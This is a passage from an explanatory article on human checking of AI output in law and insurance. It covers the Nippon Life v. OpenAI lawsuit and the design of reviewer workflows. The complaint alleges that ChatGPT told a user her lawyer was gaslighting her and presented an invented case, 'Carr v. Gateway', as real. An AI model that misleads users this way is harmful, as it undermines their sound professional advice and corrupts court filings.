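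Warnings have limited effects. Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The students then checked its summaries more often, but not its maths. Some said they already trusted AI with maths, and others blamed the time limit.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

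Lay people have the hardest time checking a model's answer about their legal position, because even when they have the right document, they may not know what it means in law. An American subsidiary of the Japanese insurer Nippon Life alleges in a pending lawsuit that this happened to Graciela Dela Torre, who had claimed long-term disability benefits under her employer's group policy.

Dela Torre settled a lawsuit over those benefits in January 2024 and released the insurer from further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case. Nippon Life (2026) alleges in its complaint that the lawyer explained why she couldn't, and that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was. She then dismissed her lawyers and, according to the complaint, used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case.

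The court denied the motion in February 2025, ruling that second thoughts about a settlement were no reason to reopen the case. Nippon Life says Dela Torre followed that motion with 21 others, a subpoena and eight notices and statements. It counts another 44 motions and similar papers in a second lawsuit, along with 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT drafted or helped to draft all of them.

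One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, but the insurer says no case with that name and citation exists. The complaint alleges that when someone asked ChatGPT about the case, its answer presented the case as real, summarised it and gave the same citation. If so, Dela Torre could not have caught the error by asking ChatGPT to confirm the case.

Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping to abuse the court process and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*.

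OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is a research aid, not a person, and doesn't practise law, and that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. It also says that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use the tool, and that it was up to the judge in her cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate (RTÉ, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). The insurer replies that OpenAI is responsible for its own product. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) described both sides' arguments.

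The court hasn't ruled on what ChatGPT told Dela Torre or how much it influenced her. By the insurer's own account, she wanted to challenge the settlement before she uploaded the letter, so ChatGPT may have encouraged a decision she had nearly made. But she already had a correct answer from a professional and allegedly trusted the chatbot's instead. Disclaimers in the terms of use don't help much when someone does this. Other people may well be in the same position, since Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers.

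### Rules that rely on a human check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) summarises it as requiring lawyers to know the risks, verify all outputs and supervise how others use the tools. The opinion itself, however, expects more or less checking depending on the tool and the task. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) points out that this opinion and similar state guidance have made it much harder for lawyers to plead ignorance of invented material.

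The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and many states have issued their own versions. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme of controls, stricter where AI could do consumers more harm, but a person doesn't have to make every decision. One factor in assessing that harm is how far people are involved in the final decision. An insurer could therefore cite its human reviewers as a reason for lighter controls, which makes sense only if the reviewers catch the errors.

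Health insurance has firmer rules for denials. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, also require a suitable health professional to review such denials. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 goes further by requiring a medical director to review each of these denials individually, use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. These rules cover medical necessity, so they wouldn't help a homeowner whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim for a burst pipe.

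All these rules usefully assign responsibility to a person, but they don't ensure that the person has enough time to catch errors. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each default judgment file, or roughly four seconds a page. Law students who checked the files carefully to create an answer key for Worledge and colleagues took 14 minutes on average. In a sample of 92 requests that people had decided without the AI assistant, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

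An insurer can calculate whether its reviewers have enough time to check files properly. If a proper check takes 14 minutes and a reviewer has to approve 60 files a day, the work would take 14 hours. The reviewer will have to skim, even if the procedure manual requires a full check.

Access to the source matters as much as time. A medical director who sees only the model's summary and its recommended denial is much like the participants who judged answers by their explanations, although medical training should help. The radiologists' results also suggest that an instruction to use independent judgment is hard to follow after reading a recommendation. Insurers could make this easier by changing what the reviewer sees first.

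### Designing the reviewer's task

The most direct way to get an independent opinion is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. The blind second reading in the Broiler Chicken case works on the same principle. Deciding first also exposes clauses the model missed, because the reviewer isn't working from the model's list.

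The drawback is the time it takes, since the reviewer has to read the file without the model's help. Firms will probably want to reserve this for decisions where an error would do serious harm and is unlikely to come to light, such as refusals of large claims. In a quicker version, the adjuster would record a few decisive facts, such as the date of the loss and the policy form in force, before seeing the model's answer.

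Showing the source passage beside the model's answer preserves most of the time saved by using the model. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A quotation with a link to the page makes a factual answer easy to check, but helps much less when the answer depends on how several clauses fit together.

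Checking that a quotation is correct, whether by hand or automatically, won't reveal an amendment that the model missed, so reviewers also need to see which documents it searched. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that flags unsupported claims and possible omissions in summaries for a person to check.

Reviewing only the answers that software flags as doubtful takes even less staff time, but current confidence scores limit the savings. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of its valid answers. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 answers from that model, 750 right and 250 wrong. It could accept at most about 375 right answers and 20 wrong ones without review, so its staff would have to check the other 605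 or so.

The 20 accepted errors would reach customers without human review. Reviewers may also come to assume that unflagged answers are safe, so random spot checks should include them.

A firm can find out whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Suppose an insurer adds 50 wrong answers to a month's work and the reviewers catch 35, or 70%. If they also caught 140 real errors that month, there were probably about 200 real errors in total, and 60 got through. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be from 56% to 81%, so the number of real errors missed could be between about 30 and 110.

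The estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Invented clauses are easy to spot, so a test made up of them would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The insurer should copy real mistakes from past files, such as an outdated deductible or an exclusion without its exception, and mix them in at a low rate so that reviewers don't start expecting them. It also has to keep a list of the planted answers and correct each one before a letter goes out.
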